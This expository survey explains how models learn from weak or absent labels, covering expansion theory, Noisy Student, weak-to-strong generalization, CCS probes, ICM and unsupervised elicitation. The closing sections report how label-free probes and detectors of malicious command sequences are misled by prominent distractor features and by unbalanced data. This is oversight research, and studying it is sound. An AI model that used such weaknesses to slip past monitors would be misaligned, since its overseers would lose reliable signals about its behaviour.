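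3. Only a small share of images, μ, can change their true class when altered.

The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the labels and its inconsistency across altered copies. If c is the smaller of C and 1/a, then

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

If 10% of the labels in every class are wrong, with C at 9 and μ at zero, the student's error is at most 2.5%. Raising μ to 1% raises this limit to 4.75%. If μ is zero but C is 3.5, the limit is 8%.

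The proof works by counting labels. Take 1,000 dog photographs, 100 of them labelled "cat", and a student that always gives neighbours the same class. If the student repeats 50 of the mistakes, it must also predict "cat" for every neighbour of those 50 photographs. With C at 9, that makes at least 450 photographs, of which at most 100 have wrong labels. The student therefore contradicts at least 350 correct labels and matches 50 wrong ones, so it would fit the labels better by predicting "dog".

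The first cluster in the table meets the conditions if it makes up the whole class. The theorem then guarantees an error of at most 10%, although the student makes no mistakes. The second cluster does not meet them, even as a small part of a class with mostly correct labels, because its 60 mislabelled photographs have only 100 neighbours in total, counting themselves, which is a factor of 1.7, well below 3. The earlier cluster of 100 dogs, where every pseudo-label was wrong, fails for the same reason.

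Stronger alterations, like those in UDA and FixMatch, raise C by giving each image more neighbours, but they also raise μ if they change an image's class.

The theorem has two limits. It covers a single round with fixed labels, so it doesn't rule out the drift that can occur when a network keeps replacing its own pseudo-labels. It also assumes expansion among all the images that could occur, because the photographs in a training set are usually too different to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues used an image generator to check whether this assumption was plausible. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified neighbours among the images it could generate, but nothing nearly as close among 100,000 training images, so a real network has to generalize well enough to connect images it wasn't trained on.

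### Noisy Student

Researchers had already done large-scale training of students that beat their teachers. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) trained a teacher on ImageNet's labels and used it to label 300 million other images. They discarded images the teacher labeled with a confidence of 0.3 or less and balanced the number of images per class, which left 81 million different images. They then trained a student at least as large as the teacher on these images and ImageNet, and used it as the next teacher.

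The teacher labelled unaltered images, while the student had to reproduce those labels from strongly altered ones with parts of its network switched off. Accuracy over three rounds was 87.6%, 88.1% and 88.4%, with no sign of mistakes building up. The final score was a record at the time, compared with 85.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet's labels alone.

The alterations mattered, as the theorem would suggest. In a test with a smaller network, the teacher scored 84.0%, a student trained with all the noise scored 85.1%, and a student trained without noise on the unlabelled images scored 84.3%. This teacher was already accurate because it had learned from more than a million labelled images, so we can infer little from the result about training with a handful of labels.

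### A strong model with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a more extreme gap between teacher and student. To study whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, they used a small language model in place of the people. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest.

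They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same large model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 50% of the gap.

On 22 language tasks converted to yes-or-no questions, ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often over half with the largest students. On chess puzzles, it recovered almost nothing with the weakest teachers. It usually recovered about 10% on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

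Unlike the image classifiers in earlier experiments, which started from random weights, these students are large language models that have already learned much of what they need for these tasks. The weak labels therefore mainly have to show which task to perform. Burns and colleagues also found that larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, even though they had more capacity to fit them.

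### Expansion in movie reviews

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) extends the expansion argument to this setting. It requires the student's prediction for an example to match its predictions for most of the example's neighbours, rather than all of them. It also covers examples that the teacher leaves unlabelled.

They tried it on movie reviews with a crude teacher that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", labeled it negative if "incredible" appeared less often, and gave no label otherwise. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly and learn nothing more. They instead trained a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pre-trained model that turns text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning.

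The researchers used language models to write paraphrases of the reviews and counted these as neighbours. Expansion here compares shares of two groups, so a value of 0.85 means that if a set contains 20% of the correctly labelled reviews, its paraphrases include at least 17% of the wrongly labelled ones. They estimated expansion only for sets that arose in repeated training runs, so the true minimum could be lower. The student's error is the highest from five runs.

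| True class | Estimated expansion | Teacher's error | Theoretical limit for student | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. On reviews that the teacher had left unlabelled, the student's error rates were 16% and 29%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The theory correctly distinguished the two classes, but two classes in one dataset are a small test.

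*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the same theory to argue that dropping weak labels with low confidence lowers the teacher's error rate, and with it the limit on the student's error. In earlier experiments by Burns and colleagues, keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of weak labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped helping once around 70% to 80% were right. Filtering this strictly also discards at least 80% of the data.

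### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning still trains the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy against the weak label + α × cross-entropy against the student's own hardened answer

The hardened answer is a hard pseudo-label that equals 1 if the student's probability of "yes" exceeds a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Using this loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the two labels. The table shows this average when the hardened answer is "no".

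| Weak label's probability of "yes" | Target with α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The mixing weight α rose linearly from zero over the first 20% of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. For the largest students, α passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. From then on, the target for each example favours the student's answer, however certain the teacher is and whichever of them is right. Training on other examples can still change that answer. The method therefore relies on the student having picked up the task from the weak labels by that point.

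The threshold t contains an assumption about class proportions. According to the appendix, the researchers set it separately for each batch so that exactly half of the examples counted as "yes". If the student gives four examples probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the first two become "yes" and the last two "no". This keeps the student from drifting towards one answer for everything, much as distribution alignment does for images.

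The assumption suited these tasks because the researchers had balanced the classes. If only 20% of the correct answers were "yes", at least 30% of the hardened answers would be wrong on average, even if the student ranked every example perfectly. According to the appendix, unbalanced tasks need a different proportion, estimated from the teacher's predictions. Balancing usually made little difference, though it made a large difference in a few cases. Confidence losses gave poor results when classes were very unbalanced or when the researchers left this step out.

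With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for small students, which had less knowledge of their own. The researchers had tuned the method on smaller models and eight of the tasks, so the largest model's gain on the full set of tasks did not come from tuning alone.

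The student also agreed with its teacher less often, mainly because it copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In a few cases it matched the correct labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on. Stopping training at the best moment, which the researchers could find only by checking the correct labels, helped less with the confidence loss than with ordinary fine-tuning. When the models differed greatly in strength, it added about 5 points to the performance gap recovered with the confidence loss, compared with about 15 for ordinary fine-tuning. This is another sign that the confidence loss had already prevented much of the overfitting to weak labels.

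Plain entropy minimization generally worked less well when the researchers fine-tuned whole models. They also tried a consistency loss, which penalized different answers to a question and its paraphrase, but it didn't improve results on the tasks they tested. Perhaps a large pre-trained model already treats paraphrases alike, so the consistency that expansion theory requires comes mostly from pre-training.

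Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment may be too easy. The large models were trained on a great deal of human writing, including answers as good as those the researchers wanted to draw out, whereas a model that surpasses people would have no such examples to learn from. People's mistakes may also be easier for a language model to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

### Later tests of the loss

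Later studies used smaller students and found less consistent gains. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on labels from two weaker models. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) and questions about everyday situations (CosmosQA). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Teacher and task | Teacher | Ordinary fine-tuning | Confidence loss | Selective method | Correct labels |
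|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 73.4 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 82.5 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The confidence loss helped in four of the six cases and made almost no difference in one. In the sixth, BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher, it made the student perform worse than its teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning had barely improved on the teacher in that case, so the student's own answers were probably a poor source of further labels.

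The selective method is designed to use the student's answers only where they are reliable. It trains the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If this probability is above 0.8, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions in the batch. The method did best in all six cases, but it has an advantage over the confidence loss because the student learns to estimate this probability using correct labels from another dataset.

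Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, changed the loss against the weak labels instead. Ordinary cross-entropy averages the student's log-probabilities using the teacher's probabilities as weights. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the two roles:

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ student's probability × log(teacher's probability)

If the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, ordinary cross-entropy is lowest when the student also gives it 0.7. Reverse cross-entropy falls from 0.611 at that point to 0.357 when the student is certain of "yes". Like the confidence loss, it therefore rewards certainty, but in the teacher's top answer rather than the student's.

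A student that already disagrees confidently with its teacher can keep its answer under reverse cross-entropy. If the student gives "yes" a probability of only 0.02, ordinary cross-entropy pushes the logit for "yes" up by 0.68, while reverse cross-entropy pushes it up by only 0.017. This smaller push protects the student's confident answers whether they are right or wrong.

In experiments that trained GPT-2 models to predict people's preferences, reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10 of 12 settings. Reverse KL divergence, a related loss, beat ordinary KL divergence in all 12. Adding the confidence loss gave a modest further gain. Yao and colleagues warned that reverse losses could amplify the errors of a very unreliable teacher.

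*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares these losses on two preference datasets, each with six teacher-student pairs. On the helpfulness dataset, where students scored 66% to 71%, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy for all six pairs, by up to 1.7 points. On the harmlessness dataset, where students scored 93% to 97%, it beat cross-entropy for only one pair. Reverse cross-entropy followed the same pattern. The students may have made too few errors on the harmlessness dataset for sharpening their answers to help much, though the BoolQ result shows that sharpening can also fail when accuracy is low.

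The researchers' own loss uses reverse cross-entropy where the teacher is unsure and ordinary cross-entropy elsewhere. It beat ordinary cross-entropy for all 12 pairs, by 0.03 to 3.2 points, and beat the confidence loss for 11 of them.

### Does disagreement predict improvement?

Another line of theory starts from how much the student disagrees with its teacher. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, derived a limit of this form:

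student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + ε

Their proof requires the set of possible students to be convex, meaning that any average of two possible students is also a possible student. This usually isn't true of deep classifiers. Xu and colleagues removed the requirement and gave a formula for the remainder ε. When they wrote the limit in terms of cross-entropy, the entropy of the student's predictions appeared as a positive term, so they concluded that more confident students are more likely to beat their teachers.

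A student could be confident, disagree with its teacher and still be wrong, and the remainder ε has to account for such cases. This remainder depends partly on the distance between the student's log-probabilities and those of an average teacher, which can grow without limit as the student approaches certainty. Lower entropy therefore improves the guarantee only if ε stays small.

According to the theory, ε is zero if the student matches the average of all the teachers that could have led to it. Nobody can compute that average directly, so Xu and colleagues approximated it by fine-tuning several copies of a weak model on separate data and combining their predictions. Students trained on the combined labels had a lower test loss than students trained on a single teacher's labels. Combining teachers cancels some of the mistakes that only one of them makes, but not the mistakes they share.

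More data would not remove shared mistakes either. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) analyses a family of models in which the strong model already contains the right concept. It proves that training on weak labels gives a biased result, even if the strong model refines the labels first. A third procedure would converge on the right answer in theory, but the paper leaves open how to make it practical for language models.

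### Pre-trained image models

Pre-trained image models also contain knowledge that a few labels can draw out, but in the earlier comparison FixMatch often failed to use it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that noisy pseudo-labels damage what the model has already learned when training updates all of its weights. Updating only a small part of the model improved the semi-supervised methods, but it also improved training on labels alone.

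The next table shows average accuracy (%) with AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules to a frozen model. It separates the effect of self-training from the effect of combining several teachers.

| Training | Starting from CLIP | Starting from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.6 | 51.6 |
| FixMatch | 53.7 | 47.7 |
| SoftMatch | 56.3 | 48.5 |
| Self-training on the model's own pseudo-labels | 56.7 | 52.5 |
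| Pseudo-labels pooled over two ways of fine-tuning | 59.7 | 58.0 |
| Pseudo-labels pooled over both models as well | 61.0 | 61.5 |

A model that learned from its own pseudo-labels gained only about one point. With LoRA, the other fine-tuning method, it scored 1.0 point lower with CLIP and 3.1 points lower with DINOv2 than it did with labels alone. Most of the improvement came from pooling. In another test, on texture images, the gains shrank as Zhang and colleagues added more sources, and they recommend using two to four.

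The older methods still helped greatly on some tasks. With one label per class on satellite images, SoftMatch raised the accuracy of CLIP with LoRA from 59.5% to 78.7%. On judging distance in driving scenes, SoftMatch lowered accuracy in all eight combinations of model, fine-tuning method and number of labels, possibly because altering these images is more likely to change the correct answer. Shifting a driving scene can push the nearest car out of view, while a shifted satellite picture of a forest still shows a forest.

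## Labelling data with a language model by consistency and confidence alone

In the weak-to-strong experiments, a teacher's labels still showed the student which task to perform. Label-free supervision has no teacher, and trains a model or uses it to label data based only on the model's own consistency, agreement or confidence. Most of the information that labels would have provided must therefore come from what the model learned in pre-training.

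### A probe trained on contradictions

When a language model reads a text, each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

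1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts must be true and the other false.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations at the end of each.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could separate each pair by its last word.
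4. Train the probe to give each text a probability of being true, using the loss below.

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is the confidence loss.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
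| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with images, each term penalizes a useless solution that the other does not. Giving every text a probability of 0.5 is perfectly consistent but has a confidence loss of 0.25, while giving every text a probability of zero minimizes the confidence loss but is inconsistent.

The second and third rows have the same loss, so the loss does not distinguish a perfect probe from one that calls every true statement false. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and with "true" and "false" swapped, then reported the higher accuracy. They therefore used the true labels only to choose, for each test, which side of the probe meant "true", and no probe could score below 50%.

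The researchers tested CCS on ten balanced datasets with six language models, all released by 2021. Average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% when the models answered directly and the threshold was set so that each answer came up half the time. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. These averages leave out one model that had trained on most of the datasets. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model was still 83.8% accurate.

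### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the CCS loss doesn't single out truth. The case for CCS was that few features of a text besides truth would flip between a statement and its negation, but any way of dividing the questions into two groups gives a feature that does. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" text a probability of 1 and the "No" text 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others. Its loss is zero, although its outputs have nothing to do with the right answers.

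The proof doesn't show that a simple probe can represent every such division, or that training would find it. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS had classified the original reviews well, but it was 50% accurate on the altered ones. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which data vary most, also picked out the word, though neither of these standard methods uses a consistency loss.

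It is odd that CCS could find this feature, because both texts in a pair end with the same added word, while the loss requires the probe's answer to flip between them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) offers an explanation. Language models seem to represent some combinations of features separately, for instance whether a text has either the label "positive" or the word "Banana" but not both. This combination flips within each pair. It is also equally common among the "positive" and "negative" texts, so subtracting the averages doesn't remove it.

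Their remedy is to group similar pairs first and subtract the averages within each group. In a group that contains only the "Banana" texts, the combination is the same as the label, so the subtraction removes both. On reviews with random words added, this raised the accuracy of CCS from 53% to about 77%, while a probe trained with labels reached 94%. The remedy works only if the distracting feature divides the texts into recognizable groups.

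CCS seems to depend mostly on its confidence term. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed one term at a time on five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama 2. Accuracy fell by at most 6 points without the consistency term, but by 26 to 35 points without the confidence term. When they replaced the confidence term with other ways of preventing the 50/50 solution, accuracy was still 21 to 41 points lower than with the full loss. They found that the confidence term draws probes towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, since larger values give more extreme probabilities. This helps when truth is one of the main differences between the texts, but can hurt when it isn't.

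Schouten and Bloem solved directly for the directions that differed most consistently within pairs in COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The first direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones and was close to chance at predicting truth. The second predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, so the model contained the relevant information, but pleasantness was more prominent.

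CCS can fail much as semi-supervised learning does when the cluster assumption is false and the data divide clearly, but not along the boundary between the classes. Its tendency to favour high variance also resembles the simulation by Press and colleagues, in which giving more weight to a noisy axis made a classifier more confident. Confirmation bias is a looser match. CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights sometimes settled on different features, so an early bias can persist. But training a probe doesn't change the language model's activations, so a bad probe doesn't affect the next one.

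### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced, labels a whole dataset by looking for a set of labels that fit together. Each example is a claim to mark "True" or "False", such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The score for a set of labels is

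score = α × Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

Each term in the sum measures how well the pre-trained model predicts one label from a prompt containing the others. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "True" for both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".

Mutual predictability favours collapse, because a label is very easy to predict if every other example has the same one. Suppose there are 100 claims in 50 opposing pairs. The model might predict each label with a probability of 0.90 if all the labels are correct, but 0.99 if they are all "True". The table uses α = 50, the researchers' usual starting value, and counts each contradiction in both orders, as in their formula.

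| Labelling | Predictability × 50 | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −527 | 0 | −527 |
| Everything "True" | −50 | 100 | −150 |

In this example, marking everything "True" gets the better score despite contradicting itself on every pair. The penalty is simply small next to the first term. This fits a problem that Wen and colleagues report, that maximizing the score alone still left many contradictions. Their search therefore repairs contradictions directly:

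1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, preferably an unlabelled one that is related to examples with labels. The search can also return to an example it has already labelled.
3. Show the model the other labelled examples and choose the label to which it gives the highest probability.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare all the consistent ways of labelling that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
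5. Keep the change if it improves the total score. If it lowers the score by d, keep it with probability exp(−d/T), where T falls as the search goes on.

With their settings, the search would keep a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the start and 2% of the time after 1,000 steps. Accepting such changes early on lets it escape a poor set of labels. After the search, the labels can be used as examples in a prompt or to fine-tune the model.

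ICM can revise its labels, which gives it some protection against confirmation bias. In one test, the researchers made all the initial labels wrong, and accuracy dropped only moderately. But when they started with a random or predicted label for every example, the search often got stuck in a bad solution, perhaps because each new label then had to agree with many wrong ones.

The consistency rule matters most where collapse is likely. Without it, the search almost always gave every claim the same label on Alpaca, a dataset of paired chatbot answers, but rarely did so on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For paired answers, the rule requires exactly half of the claims to be true, so it fixes the proportion of each label, as distribution alignment does. It is more reliable than alignment because the proportion follows from how the researchers built the dataset.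 The rule is less like alignment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where it only prevents two different answers from both being labelled "True", so labelling every solution "False" satisfies it.

### How good the labels were

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples for each of the first three tasks below. The fourth task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The reference labels are correct, except on Alpaca, where each training label is one person's judgement. The CCS results use the best layer and whichever assignment of the two labels gives higher accuracy.

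| Task | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 | – |

ICM scored within about a point of the correct labels on three tasks and beat the single human judgements on Alpaca. On the blog posts, people got only about 60% right, so a model trained on human labels would have learned many mistakes.

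The TruthfulQA result is not really label-free, because the consistency rule for this dataset used the true labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (January 2026). The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their true labels matched, and opposite labels if they differed. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that doesn't host a national government, so a model that labels one of them wrong has to label the others wrong too.

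The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. When Wen and colleagues randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match ICM's accuracy, prompts with the resulting labels gave clearly worse results than prompts with ICM's. Work on images would suggest the opposite, since a student model corrects scattered mistakes more easily than clustered ones. The results probably differ because the labels here mainly have to show the model what the task is. Random errors make the task harder to recognise, while ICM's errors may fall on examples that the model would get wrong anyway.

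The researchers also used a faster version of ICM to train a reward model from the pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers while the chatbot is being trained. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs of answers, the ICM reward model scored on average 6 points higher than one trained on 512 human-labelled pairs, but lower than one trained on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. On two of the hardest test sets, where most of the reward models scored close to chance, the one with 5,000 human labels reached 66%. Human labels could add knowledge that the model didn't already have, or at least couldn't easily use.

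Wen and colleagues designed one task to be impossible for their method, ICM. They supposed that someone likes poems about the sun, generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing. A model can easily detect the word "sun", but nothing in the unlabelled poems shows that the person cares about it. The classifier that swaps cats and dogs has the same limit, but it has at least found the right groups. Here, nothing led the search to group the poems by whether they mentioned the sun.

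### Where the information comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical account of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of labels as its joint probability under the pre-trained model, on a logarithmic scale:

coherence = log P(y₁ | x₁) + log P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) + log P(y₃ | x₃, y₁, y₂) + …

Coherence differs from mutual predictability because each label depends only on the ones before it. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to two claims both being false and 0.1 to both being true. Either label then determines the other, so mutual predictability is zero, its maximum, for both "True, True" and "False, False". Coherence is −2.30 for the first and −0.11 for the second. In this example ICM's measure does not reflect the model's prior probabilities, and two wrong labels can fully support each other. Confirmation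 bias is similarly circular, but it develops over repeated training rather than within a single score.

Qiu and colleagues study a semi-supervised setting, where they add a coherence penalty to training on a few labelled examples. The penalty is larger for labellings that are improbable under the pre-trained model. They prove that, among penalties of this kind, the one based on the prior closest to the process that generates the true answers has the best worst-case guarantee. They argue that a pre-trained language model is the closest approximation to that process available in practice. The theorem requires labels, and they only conjecture when maximizing coherence without labels gives the same result.

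The account also suggests that the method will fail when a pre-trained model assigns a high probability to a widespread misconception and to everything that follows from it, because the coherent labelling will then contain the misconception. The method assumes that the model's knowledge favours the right answers, just as semi-supervised learning on images relies on an assumption about where the inputs lie.

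### Repeated pseudo-labelling with a language model

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM were responsible for its results, and tried several simpler methods on the same datasets. The most successful is close to ordinary pseudo-labelling:

1. Ask the pre-trained model to label a random subset of the examples, with no examples in the prompt.
2. Make the labels consistent. For a maths problem, mark the solution with the highest score "True" along with any that reach the same answer, and mark the rest "False". If no solution scores above zero, mark them all "False".
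3. Put some of these labelled examples in a new prompt, half of them "True" and half "False", and use it to label another subset.
4. Make the new labels consistent and use them in a longer prompt.

Each method's score is how much of the performance gap it closed between a model given no examples or training and the same model given correct labels. The ranges show the variation across datasets.

| Method | Gap recovered by prompting | Gap recovered by fine-tuning |
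|---|---|---|
| A few examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Repeated labelling with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The second row should be read against the first, where random labels recovered more than half of the gap despite containing no information about which claims are true. Even with random labels, the examples show the model what kind of task it faces and how to format its answer. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy within a point of that achieved with correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels reached at most about 61%, compared with about 68% for correct ones. Recovering most of the gap on these datasets is therefore a fairly low bar, as Shrivastava and colleagues themselves conclude.

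Selecting confident predictions, the main safeguard in FixMatch, added little. The researchers kept only the 64 most confident "True" labels and the 64 most confident "False" ones out of each 512. This helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but over more rounds it was not much better than choosing at random. One reason is that the most confident quarter of the first predictions on GSM8K and Alpaca were only slightly more accurate than average. The comparison with FixMatch is also inexact because prompting doesn't change the model's weights. A wrong label in a prompt affects the predictions made with that prompt but disappears when the next prompt replaces it, so a threshold prevents less lasting damage.

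Fine-tuning does change the weights, and it brought the earlier problem back. The model labels 512 examples, trains on them, and then labels the next 512 with its updated weights. This worked with about 2,000 examples. On the larger GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which have around 30,000 examples, correct labels raised accuracy by about 10 more points, but the label-free methods gained less, and usually nothing. Some collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

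Labelling all the examples once and keeping those labels avoided the collapse, which is good evidence that the repeated relabelling caused it, not the quality of the first labels. Repeated relabelling is the closest match to confirmation bias in this line of work, because the model keeps replacing its own pseudo-labels and cannot recover if they drift. It is more like running Tent on a long stream of images than like FixMatch, which trains on some correct labels at every step. An accuracy near 50% could mean that the model gave nearly every claim the same label, or that its labels had become unrelated to the truth, so "collapse" may not mean exactly what it means for images.

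With fixed labels, one method did clearly worse on the small training sets than it did with relabelling. The methods that used examples in the prompt did no better with fixed labels on the large sets than on the small ones. Relabelling helps while the model is improving and does harm afterwards, but without true labels nobody can tell when it starts to do harm.

ICM seems to have a similar weakness. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca with settings that its developers had confirmed. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it rose to about 65%, then fell to about 60%. The researchers chose not to report the peak as the result because a user without labels wouldn't know to stop there. Other researchers told them of similar problems. ICM is also slow because each step rechecks every existing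 label. Labelling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while repeated prompting labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Features more prominent than truth

The datasets in these experiments were roughly balanced, every claim had a right answer, and truth was among the most prominent differences between the claims. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, built datasets that each lacked one of these conveniences. They tested several methods, including CCS, PCA and repeated prompting, on Llama 3.1 models, but did not test ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model.

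For the first challenge, they gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each maths problem and marked one at random with a distracting feature. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with the marked solution's answer, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The regrouping remedy from Laurito and colleagues, which had worked well for random words, made little difference to the effect of the professor's opinion.

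Asking explicitly for the right feature often didn't help. Canavan and colleagues asked the model whether statements by politicians and others were factually correct. For every method except one that combined many PCA directions, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the question was instead whether a statement was left-wing, the answers from all the methods tracked political leaning. On comments from a news site, every label-free method except repeated prompting tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the question was about sexual explicitness.

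The cluster assumption fails here too, but the failure is harder to detect. Grandvalet and Bengio had some labels to reveal the failure in their simulation, but these methods are meant for cases where no one has reliable labels to check against. A method that sorts statements by political leaning would look consistent and confident.

### Unbalanced data

The second challenge was imbalance between right and wrong solutions. CCS subtracts the average activations of the "True" and "False" texts to remove the effect of the last word. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every text ending in "True" is false and every text ending in "False" is true. Truth then coincides with the last word, so the subtraction should remove the effects of both.

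On the maths problems, this expectation held only for correct solutions: CCS and PCA probes did much worse when trained on those alone. Probes trained only on wrong solutions did about as well as those trained on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it. Wrong solutions may vary in how obviously wrong they are, which would leave some variation related to truth after the subtraction, while correct solutions may vary less.

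Results were less encouraging in a more realistic test, which was to detect sequences of computer commands that download and run malicious software. The methods were trained on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The researchers measured the chance that a method ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so guessing scores 0.50. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no label-free method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements from an unrelated and much easier task, comparing the size of numbers, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one. Some of the label-free methods did poorly even on balanced data, which Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, attribute partly to prominent features such as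 the length of the answer.

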